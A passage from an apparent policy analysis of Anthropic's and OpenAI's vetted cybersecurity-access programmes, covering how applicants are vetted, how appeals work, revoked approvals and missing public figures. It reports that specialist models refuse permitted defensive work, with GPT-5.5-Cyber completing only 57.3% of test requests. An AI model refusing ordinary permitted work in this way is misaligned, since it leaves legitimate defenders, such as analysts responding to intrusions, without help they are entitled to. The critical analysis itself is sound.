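Anthropic has published its grounds for rejecting organizations. It considers what they do, whether it can verify them, and whether someone could divert their access or force them to hand it over. It is also more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable but leave much to Anthropic's judgement, and the company can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. OpenAI's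 support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

Anthropic makes decisions about the Specialized tier with the US government. This gives a private company's decisions some public authority, but a power company in another country may not find that reassuring.

Both developers defend selective access as a response to a temporary problem. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a limited time to benefit from advanced AI before similar attack capabilities become widely available. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that making safeguards "both strong and precise enough" was a major challenge, since cybersecurity has helpful and destructive uses. These arguments explain why somebody should choose who gets access first, but not why the developer should make that choice without an independent appeal.

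### Approved users who are still blocked

Approved users still encounter false positives. In August, Axios reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's specialist model for approved users, completed only 57.3% of the test requests and refused the rest or left them incomplete. OpenAI says it built GPT-5.6-Cyber partly in response to complaints from such researchers.

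Anthropic tells CVP members to expect some refusals of permitted work while it refines its safeguards. OpenAI asks users to report clearly defensive requests that it blocks unexpectedly. Both companies are open about the problem, but later improvements to a classifier don't help an analyst who is blocked while responding to an intrusion.

Some of these blocks come from setup problems rather than the classifier. The administrator may not have assigned the exception, or the user may be in the wrong workspace or have left the setting off. These failures are a drawback of narrow exceptions that are off by default. They cause complaints, but an administrator can usually fix them quickly.

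OpenAI has also cancelled some individual approvals that it had wrongly granted or recorded, or at least found unreliable. After a technical error in its verification process, it removed access from an undisclosed number of Blue accounts, apologized and told the affected users to apply again.

### Public rules and missing figures

Outsiders can study the rules of both programmes in detail, but few figures on how well the programmes work are public. OpenAI's completion rates are public, but they come from a prepared test rather than members' daily work, and a high rate doesn't show that the right people made the requests.

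To judge the CVP or Daybreak, outsiders would need to know how many approved accounts the developers suspended for misuse and how long they took to notice it. They would also need to know what share of members' legitimate requests the safeguards blocked, preferably for each tier. The number of suspensions alone would be hard to interpret, because zero could mean that the vetting works or that the monitoring misses abuse. An independent reviewer would therefore have to examine a random sample of members' activity, including activity that raised no alarm.
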